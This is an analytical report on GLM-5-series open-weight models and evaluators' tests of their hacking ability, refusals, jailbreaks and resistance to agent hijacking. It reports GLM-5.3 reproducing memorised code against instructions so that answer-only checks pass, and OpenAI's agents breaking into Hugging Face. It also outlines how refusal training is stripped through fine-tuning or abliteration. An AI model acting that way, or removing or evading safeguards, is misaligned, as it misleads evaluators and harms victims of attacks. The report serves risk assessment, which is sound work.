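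After four more months of development, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on short hacking tasks but still trailed Opus 4.6 on the long one. GLM-5 was therefore very probably behind both in February, which fits with it scoring far below Opus 4.6 on CyberGym.

A model that only matches an older one can still be a concern if it is cheaper to use. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers feared GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking much cheaper. AISI's figures partly support that fear. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The saving is real, but probably not enough to decide whether a criminal gang can afford to attempt an attack.

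### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI sent 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and picked the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 behaved quite differently when CAISI gave it hacking tasks instead of questions about hacking. On ten ExploitBench tasks, CAISI counted how many messages a model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyberattacks unless the request is openly malicious. An attacker doesn't need to state a criminal purpose, so safeguards that did well on the 30 requests offer little protection.

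Security engineers also write attacks to prove that a flaw is real, so there is a fair reason for a model to accept such tasks. A model that refused all of them would be useless to many people who fix software.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI, which keeps the questions private, scored whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It did not score correctness, so a detailed wrong answer would count against a model as much as an equally detailed right one.

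CAISI tested the public versions of the American models, which come with filters that Anthropic and OpenAI run on their servers. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without adding any filters, as a person hosting the model themselves might do. This is the right comparison for judging what an attacker can get hold of. It is weaker evidence about whether Z.ai trained its model worse, because the filters also affect the results. Z.ai's own hosted service might have blocked more.

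GLM-5.2 did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward private files. CAISI placed attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks for each situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks tailored to the model being tested. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so CAISI says only that the model is "probably" more robust.

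### SaferAI's harsher result

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 accepted every offensive-cyber task and every dual-use biology task that the safety nonprofit SaferAI set. (Dual-use knowledge can serve both harmless research and weapons.) Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test with it.

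SaferAI's findings on cyberattacks agree with CAISI's more than they seem to. SaferAI set tasks, and CAISI also saw no refusals when it set tasks. The refusals that CAISI recorded came from requests that spelled out a malicious purpose. So GLM-5.2 did have a safeguard, despite what SaferAI's headline result suggests, but it depended heavily on how the user phrased the request.

The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models, so it must have refused some questions. The most likely reason for the difference is that the evaluators tested different material. SaferAI's dual-use tasks presumably had legitimate uses, while CAISI may have chosen more obviously dangerous questions. Both evaluators found that GLM-5.2 blocked less than the American models they tested.

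SaferAI and CAISI differ more on method. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. But Opus 4.7's refusals left SaferAI's cyber test unfinished, so the test can't measure how good that model is at hacking. CAISI avoided this problem by measuring ability with the filters off and refusals with the filters on. Its estimates of how far GLM-5.2 lagged in cyber ability are therefore the better ones to use, while SaferAI's results give an idea of what an ordinary customer would run into.

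Neither result shows how often GLM-5 would have refused in February. In the *Blind Refusal* study, GLM-5 refused nearly all requests to evade legitimate rules, but those were questions in plain language. GLM-5.2 also did well on plain requests, which gave CAISI no indication of how it would act when given a vulnerable program and tools.

### Why the safeguards come off

A company that hosts a model can screen requests with a classifier (a smaller program that flags dangerous ones), monitor how customers use the model and ban those who abuse it, but downloaded weights come with none of these safeguards.

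Trained refusals come with the download because they are part of the model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them. One method is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies. Another is abliteration, which compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers. If the refusals share a consistent pattern, editing the weights can suppress it, so that the model mostly stops refusing but keeps its other abilities. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights.

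CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It calls its results a lower bound, meaning they show how easily people could misuse the model with prompts alone.

Closed models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can patch their models, but Z.ai can't patch a copy on somebody else's computer.

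All of this has applied to GLM-5 since its release. Its refusals hardly matter against a determined attacker, so the important question is what the model can do. Better refusals would still have stopped casual misuse, since most people use hosted copies and wouldn't edit a 1.5-terabyte model to get an answer.

Resistance to hijacking is an exception, because the owner of an agent wants it to ignore instructions hidden in a stranger's email and has no reason to remove that protection. GLM-5.2's good results in resisting hijacking benefit its users more than its refusals benefit the public.

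### The case for releasing the weights anyway

AISI warns that an open release is irreversible but also lists its benefits. Users can run the model without sending data to its developer and adapt it to their needs, and nobody else can change or withdraw the model they depend on. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

Defenders have already benefited from GLM-5.2 in at least one case. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used it to investigate a breach of its systems by OpenAI's models, after safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping. Not every refusal should count as a success, because Hugging Face was the victim and needed help with material that looks like an attack.

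Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week. I think Papadatos has the stronger argument only where defenders are slow, and a company like Hugging Face can adapt faster than a hospital.

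*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, raises a different objection. It suggests that "the alarm may exceed the threat" because the models aren't yet good enough, and cites the British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running its own code, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable models, tested with their safeguards off, achieved it on 20 tasks on average.

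In the same assessment, Kimi K3 completed AISI's whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result doesn't mean Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company, though many organisations are less well run.

The argument is stronger for GLM-5 than for the models that followed it. GLM-5.2 got only to step 11 on average and scored below Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, and GLM-5 was weaker still. The evidence on biology is also incomplete. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists human uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with the model and a control group attempts it without, among the main ways to evaluate misuse. CAISI's biology test was not an uplift trial, so it can't show whether GLM-5.2's answers would get a would-be attacker any further than a search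 engine would.

### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai took the risk more seriously, at least in public, with its next model. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, promising to release them in two weeks. traeai quotes the company as saying that the model's abilities could help defenders but also "create clear dual-use risks", and that selected security partners would evaluate it first. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

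The company had reason to be careful. It reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, almost twice GLM-5's 43.2% in February and slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, and its own agents had recently broken into Hugging Face.

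Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training could carry over to a downloaded copy. Axios noted that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The weights appeared on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, so the partners had an eleven-day head start. That is enough to run tests and perhaps report some flaws, but not enough for most organisations to install the fixes. In the spring, Anthropic had restricted its own Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who it says found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

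Outside tests of the released model began to appear in September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and that NIST estimated it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry used a different index and found a longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

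*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling a cheap rival unsafe, but Irregular's results, which AsiaOne describes, are no more favorable. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none of the offensive tasks.

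In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory despite explicit instructions not to, and reached correct answers that way. This bears on how far to trust coding scores, because the model would have passed a test that checked only its answers. Nobody has shown that GLM-5 did the same on SWE-bench Verified.

In July, CAISI saw no refusals from GLM-5.2 on hands-on hacking tasks, and in October, Irregular saw none from GLM-5.3. The delay before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 gave a few defenders some warning, but the new model was far better than GLM-5.2 at writing attacks.
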